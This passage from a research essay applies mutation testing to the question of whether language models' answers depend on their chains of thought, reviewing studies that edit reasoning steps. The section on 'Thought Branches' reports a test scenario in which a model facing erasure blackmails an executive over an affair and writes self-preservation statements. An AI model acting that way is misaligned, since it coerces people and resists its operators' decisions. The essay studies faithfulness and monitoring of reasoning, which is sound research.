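The harder the questions were for Gemma, the more often an error carried through to the answer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, showed the same order at higher rates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, did not follow this pattern, and few errors reached its answers. Early edits also carried through more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5% for Gemma), partly because an early edit leaves more steps to go wrong.

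The comparison across sets is flawed because GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical edits, so its low propagation rate might reflect weak edits. But Jia and Mu's existing data also show differences when the edits are the same. Each of the five text edits propagated more on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where the format is also the same, propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts, though the last figure is based on only 54 continuations.

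They also ran the missing combinations by writing text edits for GSM8K and making numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, a BBH task.

| Propagation, Gemma (%) | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edits | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Text edits | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Text edits had little effect on GSM8K either, so the low rate there comes mostly from the questions. With numerical edits, propagation was sixteen times higher on the hard arithmetic. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of its explanatory power to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit.

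That split makes the type of edit look less important than it is. On the hard arithmetic, the type of edit changed the propagation rate by 46 points, whereas going from easy to hard with text edits changed it by only 12. Numerical edits to BBH's logic and counting tasks propagated in 18.9% and 16.2% of cases. Jia and Mu explain that a changed number corrupts the work only if the work is arithmetic. The infection condition applies here too, so a low rate can result from editing something the task didn't require. The size of the change hardly mattered. On the hard arithmetic, raising a number by 1 propagated in 68.1% of cases and doubling it in 66.4%.

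The 40.9% for BBH is probably too high. Human annotators checked a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sets and found propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels, because the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. The annotators found propagation in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, so the order of the three sets is unchanged.

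Another reason for caution is that Jia and Mu count any wrong final answer as propagation, so for Ana's pens a 9 would count as well as the entailed 7. On hard questions, a model is also more likely to make errors unrelated to the edit. However, Jia and Mu found that more of the inserted wording reappeared in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests that many of those continuations did use the inserted error.

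### Disregard or unspoken repair

Silent bypass made up 94.5% of the GSM8K results. Jia and Mu take it to mean that the model reached the answer without consulting the edited chain, and they conclude that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But a model that reads "4 × 3 = 13" and writes "20 − 12 = 8" may never have used the 13, or it may have checked the 13 against the question and rejected it without saying so. In the second case, the model is using its chain.

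The labels depend heavily on how one treats this case. Jia and Mu had a language model, Claude Haiku, judge which continuations were bypasses and which were corrections. They then repeated the judging with four versions of the instructions on all 15,336 continuations that had not ended in a wrong answer. The share labelled silent bypass was 4.0% under one version and 89.2% under another. The propagation rates did not change, because the judge did not reassess the continuations that had ended in a wrong answer.

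Two human annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed best with the version that gave 89.2%. Their agreement does not show that this figure is right, because their written criteria reserved self-correction for continuations with some sign that the model had noticed the error. In one example, the edited step gives "not(True)" the value true, but the model then evaluates the whole expression correctly, treating "not(True)" as false, and never mentions the discrepancy. This is a bypass under the annotators' criteria, but it counted as a correction under the judge's original instructions because the model had calculated with the right value. The text does not show which description fits what the model did.

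Jia and Mu also argue that forcing the model to continue keeps it from working out the answer again from the question. Forcing it to continue may make this less likely, but the model can still read the question, and in the "not(True)" example it did go back to the full expression.

They also trained classifiers to predict the three outcomes from the model's internal activations. The best classifier was right 75.3% of the time, about 8 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. The classifiers learned from the judge's labels, so they inherit any errors the judge made. Classifiers trained on an earlier set of labels, based partly on keywords such as "wait", were 99.9% accurate, mostly because those labels matched the type of edit.

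The Brown University experiments give more direct evidence of unspoken repair. Kang and colleagues focused on the step that adds the tens, where the model followed the edit only 21.1% of the time. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which set how much it draws on each earlier word or number, during 20 other additions without edits. When they imposed those patterns on the edited runs, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time. As a control, they imposed patterns from other edited runs, and the rate was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern did not in itself make the model follow the edit.

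Another experiment supports the same conclusion. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Kang and colleagues inserted the altered number's internal representation at one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the edit when they inserted it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original result when they inserted it in earlier or later layers. They infer that the early layers detect the inconsistency and that the model then relies less on the altered number. If so, the model may have relied on the number in the original chain and stopped only because someone had changed it.

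Mutation testing of programs doesn't have this problem, because a computer runs a mutant by the same rules as the original. In reasoning chains, the problem means that an edit that leaves the answer unchanged can understate how much the answer depends on the chain. How often this happens is unclear. The main result concerns one step of an easy addition, and most other steps showed the effect less strongly or not at all. The model could also compare the edited number with an unaltered copy. Imposing attention is also an intervention, so 73.3% is not the rate of dependence in ordinary use.

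The same doubt applies to methods that edit a model's internal states instead of its text. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) uses such a method to measure how much of a chain's influence reaches the answer, and reports that answers are often causally independent of the chain, even when the chain is long and detailed. A model that switches to another route when an edit interferes with the first could also produce that result.

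### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering, often openly correct an error that an edit introduces. Annotators labelled 60 continuations for Kang and colleagues, all from five addition problems. The model acknowledged and corrected the error in 73.3% of them. In another 13.3%, it carried the error almost to the end but still gave the correct sum. In 10%, it added steps that made the error harmless, for instance by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. The last two patterns suggest that the model already had the answer and wrote its remaining steps to reach it.

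Kang and colleagues use these cases to criticise how Lanham and colleagues scored added mistakes. A model that corrects an error and a model that follows it to a wrong answer both appear to be reasoning with the text, but only the model that follows the error is scored as dependent on its chain. A correction also changes what the final answer depends on. If Ana's model writes "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12" and gets 8, that 8 may depend entirely on the new sentence.

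Models also recover from altered reasoning on problems harder than three-digit sums. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models on competition mathematics, science and logic. Their seven interventions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They intervened at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations each time, counting a model as robust if at least five of the eight were correct.

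The models recovered in most cases. Larger models did so more reliably, and early interventions did more damage than late ones. Brief expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", were central to recovery. However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve, and the model's own correct steps before the disturbance usually remained in place. Their results show that these models can repair a chain on questions within their abilities, but not that they can do without one.

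Recovering from noise or misleading insertions could also more than triple the length of the chain. Comparing only the final answers would count those cases as survivors, even though the edit had changed nearly everything the model wrote after it.

### Ways of asking for the answer

In Jia and Mu's experiments, the model continues from the edit. This shows how the model handles an error when given no instructions about it, including whether it repairs the error. However, the model may not continue at all. When Jia and Mu inserted text that confidently stated a wrong answer into GSM8K chains, Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the text as an answer line.

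A researcher can instead keep the rest of the chain and ask the model to answer from the edited text. In the Ana example, the model would see "4 × 3 = 13. 20 − 12 = 8." and could copy the 8 from the last step. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) edited finished GSM8K chains this way and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. It scored 97% with intact chains, 98% with the first third of the steps corrupted, and 97% with the middle third corrupted. Corrupting the last third cut the score to 21%, largely because that part contained the answer line.

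The first two thirds of such a chain may still matter, because the later steps already contained the results of the earlier ones and the edit left those results unchanged. To test Ana's first step in a finished chain, the researcher would have to carry the 13 through to "20 − 13 = 7". Even then, the experiment would show how the model processes a completed argument, which may differ from how it uses its own steps while writing them.

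In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini (2026) shows a model its own chain of thought with an error in it and asks for both the answer that follows from the altered reasoning and the answer the model reaches from scratch. The study tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems with four kinds of edit: wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. The faithfulness rate was 56.1%, pooled over 1,320 trials. The newest large models scored 67% to 69% and the smallest 35% to 42%.

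Asking for two answers separates a model's ability to follow altered reasoning from its habit of doing so. A model that gives 7 for the altered reasoning and 8 from scratch has evidently read the 13 and can reason from it. But the 56.1% rate is hard to compare with Jia and Mu's propagation rates, because following an error on request is different from following it unprompted. A companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, calls a chain decorative if an error leaves the model's answer unchanged even though the model can repeat the altered reasoning on demand. Saffarini reports this in roughly a fifth of trials. That figure and the 56.1% add up to well under 100%, so a trial that fails the first measure is not necessarily decorative.

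Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered chain contained an error. They reported one in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. At face value, these low rates make unspoken repair unlikely, since a model can hardly repair an error it cannot detect. But other results suggest that models can find and correct errors. GPT-OSS-20B corrected most of the errors in its additions, and von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 91% of chains on a multistep arithmetic benchmark. Presentation seems to matter a great deal. When Saffarini laid a chain out as "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, apparent detection rose above 95%.

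### The question-only control

If a model can get Ana's 8 straight from the question, the edit to 13 may leave the answer alone whatever the chain was doing. Garcia therefore requires a question-only control, which measures the model's accuracy when it sees the question and no chain. Corruption results are interpretable, on this view, only if

acc(f, D) − acc∅(D) > ε_min

Here f is the model and D is the set of questions. The first term is accuracy with the intact chain, acc∅(D) is accuracy from the question alone, and ε_min is the smallest gap that counts as meaningful. The gap must also be statistically significant.

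On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B passed easily, with 97% against 6%. Garcia also wrote 60 harder questions whose reasoning chains do not end by restating the answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, another small model, passed on these with 80% against 23%. Qwen scored 18% against 8%. Chance could explain that gap, so Garcia treats Qwen's results on the harder questions as descriptive only.

The condition works well for survivors, because if a model does as well without the chain, we learn little about the chain from an unchanged answer. It is too strict for kills. The LogiQA results of Lanham and colleagues would probably not meet it, because chains barely raised accuracy there, yet adding mistakes to the chains changed a good share of the answers. Those changes are still evidence that the answers depended on the chains, after allowing for answers that change by chance.

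Passing the control with a large gap does not show that the steps before the answer line matter, because a finished chain can raise accuracy by letting the model copy that line. The gap is more informative when the model writes the chain itself.

Garcia's measurements are also relevant to the silent bypasses that Jia and Mu found. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered only 10 of 100 GSM8K questions correctly from the question alone. Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, scored 86.5% with a chain, but Jia and Mu do not report its score without one. If that score is similar to Qwen's, Gemma could not have solved most of these problems without writing out some steps. Its 94.5% rate of silent bypass would then mean that it could use the question and the earlier lines to replace almost any single altered step, but still relied on the steps it wrote afterwards.

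## Choosing which edits to make

The choice of operator can largely determine an experiment's result, as it did in Jia and Mu's tests on hard arithmetic. Software engineers limit their operators mainly to save computing time. Researchers who edit reasoning chains have another reason to choose carefully, because different edits test different hypotheses about how a model uses its text.

### How engineers cut down their operators

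Mothra, a mutation tool for Fortran programs, had 22 operators, and running all their mutants took a lot of computing time. In *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutant Operators* (1996), Offutt and colleagues tried to find out how many of these operators an engineer could drop. They sorted the operators by whether they change a variable or constant, an expression, or a whole statement. For each of ten programs, they assembled tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant from a selection of the operators, then ran the same tests on the mutants from all 22.

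The five operators that change expressions were enough. They swap one arithmetic sign for another, swap one comparison sign for another, swap "and" for "or", put a sign such as a minus in front of a value, or replace a value with its absolute value. Tests that killed all the mutants from these operators also killed 99.5% of the full set, which was more than four times as large. Both mutants of the museum program come from the operator that swaps comparison signs.

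An operator was redundant in this experiment if tests written for the other operators also killed its mutants. Checking for this kind of redundancy requires a test suite that runs on every mutant, and a chain of thought has none. Deleting Ana's first step and changing the 12 in it to 13 can have different results, and neither result makes the other unnecessary. A researcher therefore has to choose operators by the question each one helps answer, rather than look for a small set that preserves the overall score.

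### Whether mutants should resemble real faults

The five sufficient operators all make tiny changes, and real faults often look different. In a 2014 survey of over 4,000 open-source projects, Gopinath and colleagues found that a typical fix changed three or four tokens and that fixes seldom matched a standard operator. A mutant that doesn't resemble a real fault can still be useful if the same tests catch both.

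With mutants written by language models, researchers can test whether resemblance helps. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) replaced one word in the description of what a program should do, then had a language model write a program to match the new description. In the museum example, "children under 12 pay 5 dollars" might become "groups under 12 pay 5 dollars", and the new program would count people instead of checking an age. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. Across 29 small programs, 55% of the mutants made from changed descriptions were not subsumed by those from a tool that swaps single tokens of code, so tests aimed at the token swaps could miss many of them.

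In a follow-up using real bugs, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, had a language model describe a program in English and then write a program from its own description, keeping the imperfect copies as mutants. They took 40 faulty pieces of code from five Python projects and simulated a developer who adds tests one at a time to kill mutants. With only 4 tests, the developer guided by round-trip mutants found about 4.3 times as many of the real faults as one guided by rule-based mutants. With 30 tests, the ratio was about 1.7. After that, the round-trip mutants led to no new tests, and the developer using them had found about 45% of the faults. The developer using rule-based mutants reached about 75% after some 60 tests. The lower ceiling for round-trip mutants may partly reflect their small number, since there were only ten per piece of code.

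Language models can also write mutants that target weaknesses in a test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) showed a model a program and its tests and asked for a subtle fault that those tests would miss. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check that the result was faulty. On one set of Python exercises, 87.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.2% when the model could not see the tests and 4.4% for a rule-based tool. On another set, the figures were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%.

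Mutants like these are good for finding gaps in a test suite but can't be used to grade it, because someone chose them to survive. Similarly, a researcher who keeps trying edits to a reasoning chain until one leaves the answer unchanged has shown that such an edit exists, but not how often answers depend on the chain.

### Operators for chains

The table below shows the main operators applied to Ana's chain with its answer line removed. The entailed answers are for a model that can still see the question.

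| Operator | Edited chain | Entailed answer | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | "20 − 12 = 8." | 8 | Whether the model needs the first step when it has the rest |
| Truncate | "4 × 3 = 12." | 8 | Whether the model needs anything after this point |
| Replace with filler | ". . . . . . . ." | 8 | Whether extra computation is enough without the content |
| Change a number | "4 × 3 = 13." | 7 | Whether the model carries this value forward |
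| Change an operation | "4 + 3 = 7." | 13 | Whether the model follows the chain's method against the question |
| Negate | "4 × 3 is not 12." | None | Whether the model registers that the chain denies the claim |
| Insert a false claim | "4 × 3 = 12. The shop adds 1 dollar for a bag." | 7 | Whether the model uses information found only in the chain |
| Reorder | "20 − 12 = 8. 4 × 3 = 12." | 8 | Whether the answer depends on the order of the steps |
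| Paraphrase | "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars." | 8 | Whether the answer depends on the wording |

Researchers can delete a step to test whether the model needs it, or replace a step to test whether the model follows the new content. A model that reasons well from the chain should still answer 8 after the deletion, but 7 after 12 is changed to 13.

Some operators give weaker evidence than they appear to. Negating a step, as in "4 × 3 is not 12", does not imply a particular new answer, so a researcher can see that the model's answer changed but cannot check whether the new answer follows from the edit. Changing the operation can produce correct arithmetic, such as "4 + 3 = 7", which is wrong only in relation to the question. A model that would notice "4 × 3 = 13" may therefore miss it.

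A test can also combine operators. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the same combination of corruption and truncation that Jia and Mu used, with up to five versions of each chain, each corrupted at a different point.

### Deleting, isolating and shuffling steps

Test results can depend heavily on the operator, even among edits that add no new content. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried three such edits on reasoning chains. They deleted one sentence at a time, showed the model one sentence on its own, and shuffled the sentences. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives their results for four models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on GSM8K school math problems.

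| Model | Task | Deleting one step changed the answer (%) | One step alone gave the original answer (%) | Shuffling changed the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reviews | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Math | 8.8 | 80.3 | 2.5 |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | Reviews | 7.2 | 89.7 | 32 |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | Math | 6.5 | 40.1 | 4.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Reviews | 16.5 | 79.5 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Math | 1.4 | 90.9 | 1.5 |
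| o4-mini | Reviews | 88.3 | 1.6 | 91 |
| o4-mini | Math | 87.5 | 1.7 | 84 |

On the reviews, deleting steps from Grok-4's chain rarely changed its answers, but shuffling the same steps changed almost a third of them. Basu and Chakraborty combine the first two edits into a single score by multiplying the rate at which deleting a step changes the answer by one minus the rate at which a single step is enough to produce it. A high score means that each step is needed and none is enough by itself. On the reviews, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.87, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.00.

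The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. A review can only be positive or negative, so a model that guessed after seeing one sentence would give its original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini did so in 1.6% of cases. It is also unclear why reordering the sentences would reverse its verdict nine times in ten. Both results would make sense if many replies contained no readable answer and the scoring counted them as changed answers.

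A similar problem affects Kimi-K2.5. Basu and Chakraborty report that it scored only 2% on the math problems without a chain and 96% with one, although deleting any single step hardly mattered. They conclude that the model needs a chain but that the steps are interchangeable, which they call "scaffolding". To rule out a problem with the output format, they tried three wordings of the prompt and got 0% each time. But without a chain the model also scored 3% on the reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that answers were missing, whatever the wording.

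Kimi scored 90.9% when shown only one step. A line such as "4 × 3 = 12" doesn't contain the answer to most word problems, so the model presumably worked out the rest again before replying. If so, it could also work out a deleted step again, which makes its low deletion rate weak evidence of whether it had used that step.

### Five edits on the same kind of problem

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared five operators on 13 models, again with GSM8K problems. They gave each model the opening of a worked solution, either intact or edited, and had it finish the problem. The table shows how each edit would look in the Ana example and the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

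| Edit | Example | Average loss | Loss for Ministral 3B | Loss for GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "4 × 3 = 17." | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Changed unit | "4 × 3 dollars = 1,200 cents." | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False opinion | "4 × 3 = 12. The problem author thinks 4 × 3 = 95." | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Skipped steps | "4 × 3 = 12. Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | "4 × 3 = 12. Many offices buy pens in bulk." | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

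Testing only with skipped steps would suggest that these models hardly need the middle of a solution, but testing with wrong calculations would show that the smallest models follow it more often than not. The ranking of the edits by harm also varies between models. The change of unit did slightly more harm than the wrong calculation for GPT 5.2, but much less for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral.

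The small losses have different causes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given an unfinished solution followed by "Therefore, the answer is:", it wrote out the missing steps anyway. The edit was meant to prompt an immediate answer but did not force one. With irrelevant additions, the printed examples contain the whole solution, including the result, so the model could copy it. This may also be why Ministral 3B scored 99% on the unedited solutions in that condition and only 78% to 86% in the other four.

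Part of the drop in scores from changing units comes from how answers are scored. One question asked how many minutes a man needs to wash his windows, and GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds, which is the right length of time in the wrong unit. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many questions don't specify a unit. They also write that unit changes lower even the largest models' scores by 20 to 30%, but their results for those models show drops of 1 to 8 points.

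The paper treats a small loss as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is a model that copes with faulty input. A test of whether answers depend on reasoning would have to count the same result as a surviving mutant. The solutions also came with the dataset, so the experiment measures how models respond to someone else's unfinished work, not to their own reasoning.

### Comparing an edit with random edits

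A changed answer may show only that the edit damaged the text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address this by comparing each edit with random edits of the same size. Most of their experiments concern the words of an input and not a chain of thought. They start from a method that ranks the words by their supposed importance to the model, keep the top fifth, and remove the rest in one of two ways. Deletion drops the other words, and infill replaces them with words from other examples. They then measure how much of the model's confidence in its original prediction is left:

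retention = (s(edited) − s(empty)) / (s(original) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's confidence, and "empty" means the prompt with no text to classify. In their example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and 50% confident with no text. The ranking keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the confidence to 72%, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. Infilling them instead lowers the confidence to 61%, which gives a retention of 0.39.

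Next they keep the same number of words chosen at random, repeat this 50 times, and count how often the ranking beats the random choice. The ranking wins 92% of the time with deletion and 68% with infill. A ranking no better than chance would win about 50% of the time.

The largest gap between deletion and infill came from Llama-3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, so the same ranking looked very good with deletion and worse than random with infill. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two operators agreed almost exactly (77.3% and 77.5%). Gaps as large as Llama's were rare. The choice of operator moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 points.

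For long film reviews, the direction usually reversed, and infill gave higher win rates. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infill keeps the length natural. Neither operator is therefore consistently stricter. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the result.

They also applied their comparison with random edits to chains of thought. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, they compared the raw effect of removing steps with its win rate against random removals. The two led to different conclusions in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the raw effect suggested dependence but the win rate did not. For one Llama model on common-sense questions, the raw effect scored 0.95 out of 1 but the win rate was 19%.

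To make this comparison on Ana's chain, a researcher would delete "4 × 3 = 12" in some runs and another step, picked at random, in others. If both deletions changed the answer equally often, the researcher could conclude that gaps in the chain affect the answer, but not that this step matters more than others. The answer may still depend on the step, because every step may matter about equally. The comparison is most useful for testing claims that one step matters more than the rest.

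### Text the model might have written itself

If an edit inserts "4 × 3 = 13" into a model's reasoning, the model reads a sentence it would almost never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Thought Branches*. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They make on-policy edits by resampling, which means stopping the chain of thought, having the model write a batch of possible next sentences, and keeping those that express the meaning they want.

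In Macar and colleagues' main scenario, the model is an email assistant at a company that is about to erase it. The model learns from the emails that the executive in charge is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's chains of thought that might discourage the threat, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context changed the rate of blackmail very little. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated it. A second scenario, in which the model reports the affair to others, gave similar results.

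They also checked how the model reacted in the 128 characters after the insertion. The table gives the share of insertions the model ignored, including those from a separate test on competition math problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail (%) | Ignored, reporting (%) | Ignored, math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
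| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. So if answers rarely change after handwritten edits, the reason could be the style of the edits more than the answers' independence from the chain. In math, by contrast, the model ignored handwritten sentences least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. The objection to handwritten edits may therefore be weakest for math problems, which most experiments on chains use.

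Resampling also gives less control over content. A handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" would fit almost anywhere, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan the model has just described. Macar and colleagues match sentences by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but matched sentences may still make different points. Some of the larger effect of resampled sentences may therefore come from what they say rather than from the model having generated them.

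The main argument for artificial edits is that the researcher can choose the exact content. With "4 × 3 = 13", the researcher knows the entailed answer is 7, can check for it, and can give every model the same error. Resampling might never produce this edit, because a large model might write thousands of continuations of Ana's problem without once writing 13. An odd error is a problem mainly when the answer stays the same, so a researcher could start with artificial edits and then use resampling to follow up the cases where the answer didn't change.

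### Deleted steps that the model writes again

Resampling also exposes a weakness of deletion. If a researcher removes "4 × 3 = 12" and lets the model continue, it may begin its next sentence with "The pens cost 12 dollars". The answer stays at 8, but the experiment has only changed where the model states the 12, so it hasn't tested whether the answer depends on it.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistently a deleted idea returns. They resample from the sentence they want to remove and search the new continuation for anything close to it in meaning. If they find a match, they resample again from there. They repeat this until no match appears, and they call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience.

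They then measure the effect of a sentence S in two ways, both using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when they are identical. One version compares the model's final actions when S is present with its final actions when another sentence replaces S. The stricter version uses only continuations in which nothing similar to S appears later.

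With a single replacement, all types of sentence in the blackmail chains seemed to matter about equally. Under the stricter version, which required that the removed idea not return, sentences that formed a plan had the larger effects. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), although someone reading the chains might well have taken them for the motive.

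The stricter version can give misleading results, because it keeps only the continuations that don't contain the idea, and these may be unusual in other ways. For Ana's pens, a continuation that never mentions 12 might subtract 3 from 20 four times and reach 8. The 12 would then seem unnecessary, although the model had used a different method that doesn't need it. Macar and colleagues, who generated 100 continuations for each sentence, name the amount of computing required as the method's main limitation.

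### Checking that an edit is what it claims to be

An edit meant to introduce an error may fail to introduce one. This may have happened with up to a fifth of the edits made by Lanham and colleagues. Suppose a fifth of the edits in an experiment contain no error and never change the answer. If 40% of all the edits changed the answer, then 50% of the edits that did contain an error changed it.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) checked their edits more thoroughly. The systems they study translate steps of mathematical reasoning from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. To see whether these systems preserve mistakes or quietly correct them, they needed steps that were certainly wrong. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false or invalid.

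Three language models then judged whether the edits had worked, and on average they accepted 97.8%. GPT-5.2 appears to have been one of the judges, so it may have been judging its own edits. Four people also labelled 219 of the items and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person accepted, so the judges probably weren't too lenient. Leaving out every rejected edit changed the main results by no more than 0.01.

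Cornish and colleagues also tried a fixed set of rules, similar to the mutation operators used for programs. The rules change the last number in a step, swap an arithmetic or comparison sign, and, if neither edit is possible, insert or remove "not". The rules take little compute and are repeatable, but they are applied without regard to meaning. For example, one changed "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which is still true.

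The two kinds of edit gave similar results, differing by 2.5 percentage points on average. The exception was Goedel, the most capable of the four specialised translators. On the three harder problem sets, it turned more of the rule-based edits than of the other kind into statements a computer could prove, by 9 to 11 percentage points. Cornish and colleagues think rule-based errors are easier to spot and correct. Another possible explanation is that more of the rule-based edits left the step true, so even a faithful translation would be provable. They don't report how often this happened with the rule-based edits, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

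An edit that introduces a false step is enough to test a translator, but to test whether an answer depends on the chain, the edit must also change the answer the chain entails. If Ana's chain said "12 is an odd number, and 20 − 12 = 8", the claim about 12 would be false, but the chain would still entail 8.

### Taking operators from observed mistakes

Most chain operators are based on a researcher's idea of what an error looks like, but *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives its operators from real defects. It applies mutation testing to rubrics, the lists of criteria a language model uses to grade answers. The rubric serves as the test suite, and a damaged answer is the mutant. If the damage doesn't lower the grade enough, the rubric has a gap, and a language model revises it.

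To build the operators, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer, and had a language model list what was wrong with the worse one. They grouped the defects by how to reproduce them, for example by leaving something out, inventing a fact or breaking a line of reasoning. This gave 201 operators, each with an instruction for making the defect and a condition for when the operator applies. One operator, for answers that contain explicit reasoning, makes one step invalid but keeps the final answer. A separate check discards any mutant that lacks the intended defect or is no worse than the original.

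They then tested how often a grader using the finished rubrics picked the better of two answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 47.9% of the time with the original, unmutated rubrics. Mutating the rubrics with the collected operators raised this to 51.8%, while using operators that a language model invented for each task lowered it to 44.2%. Even 51.8% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

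The same procedure could supply operators for chains of thought. A researcher would collect wrong chains from the models under study, sort their errors into types, and write an operator for each type. If models often mistake the price of one item for the price of all of them, the operator for that error would change Ana's chain to say "The pens cost 3 dollars", which entails the answer 17. This edit contains no faulty arithmetic, unlike "4 × 3 = 13", so the model could detect the mistake only by checking the chain against the question.

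Conditions on where an operator applies would be as useful as the operators themselves. For example, restricting an operator to numbers that a later step uses would have avoided many of the number changes that had little effect in Jia and Mu's logic puzzles.

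## Edits that should not change the answer

Some edits leave the entailed answer unchanged, such as adding the false claim "12 is an odd number" to Ana's chain. If the model then answers 8, it may have followed the chain or ignored it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Software engineers have the same problem with equivalent mutants, which behave like the original program on every input. No test can catch these mutants, so their survival can be mistaken for a gap in the tests.

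### Equivalent mutants in programs

Suppose an engineer changes "age < 12" in the museum program to "abs(age) < 12", where "abs" removes any minus sign from a number. Ages are never negative, so every visitor pays the same as before and the mutant is equivalent. *Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (Offutt and Pan, 1994) describes a program that finds the smaller of two numbers, I and J. The program sets the variable Min to I, then changes Min to J if J is less than I. A mutant compares J with Min instead of I, but Min always equals I at that point, so the result never differs.

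These two cases are easy to settle, but no procedure can settle every case. According to Offutt and Pan, Budd and Angluin proved in 1982 that a procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent would yield a procedure for generating adequate tests, and vice versa. They also showed that neither procedure exists in general, even when one program is a mutant of the other.

Suppose the museum program first runs some other computation and returns a price only when that computation finishes. A mutant that charges children 6 dollars instead of 5 then differs from the original only if the computation finishes. If the computation runs forever, neither program returns a price, and the two are equivalent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish, so no procedure can classify all mutants of this kind.

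Engineers also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. For an age of −20, the original program charges 5 dollars and the "abs" mutant charges 10, so the mutant is equivalent only if nobody is allowed to enter that age. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) had to decide whether a mutant is equivalent if it gives the right result but takes ten times as long. They called a mutant equivalent if no test could tell it from the original, excluding tests that measure time or inspect a program's private code.

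### How common they are and what it costs to find them

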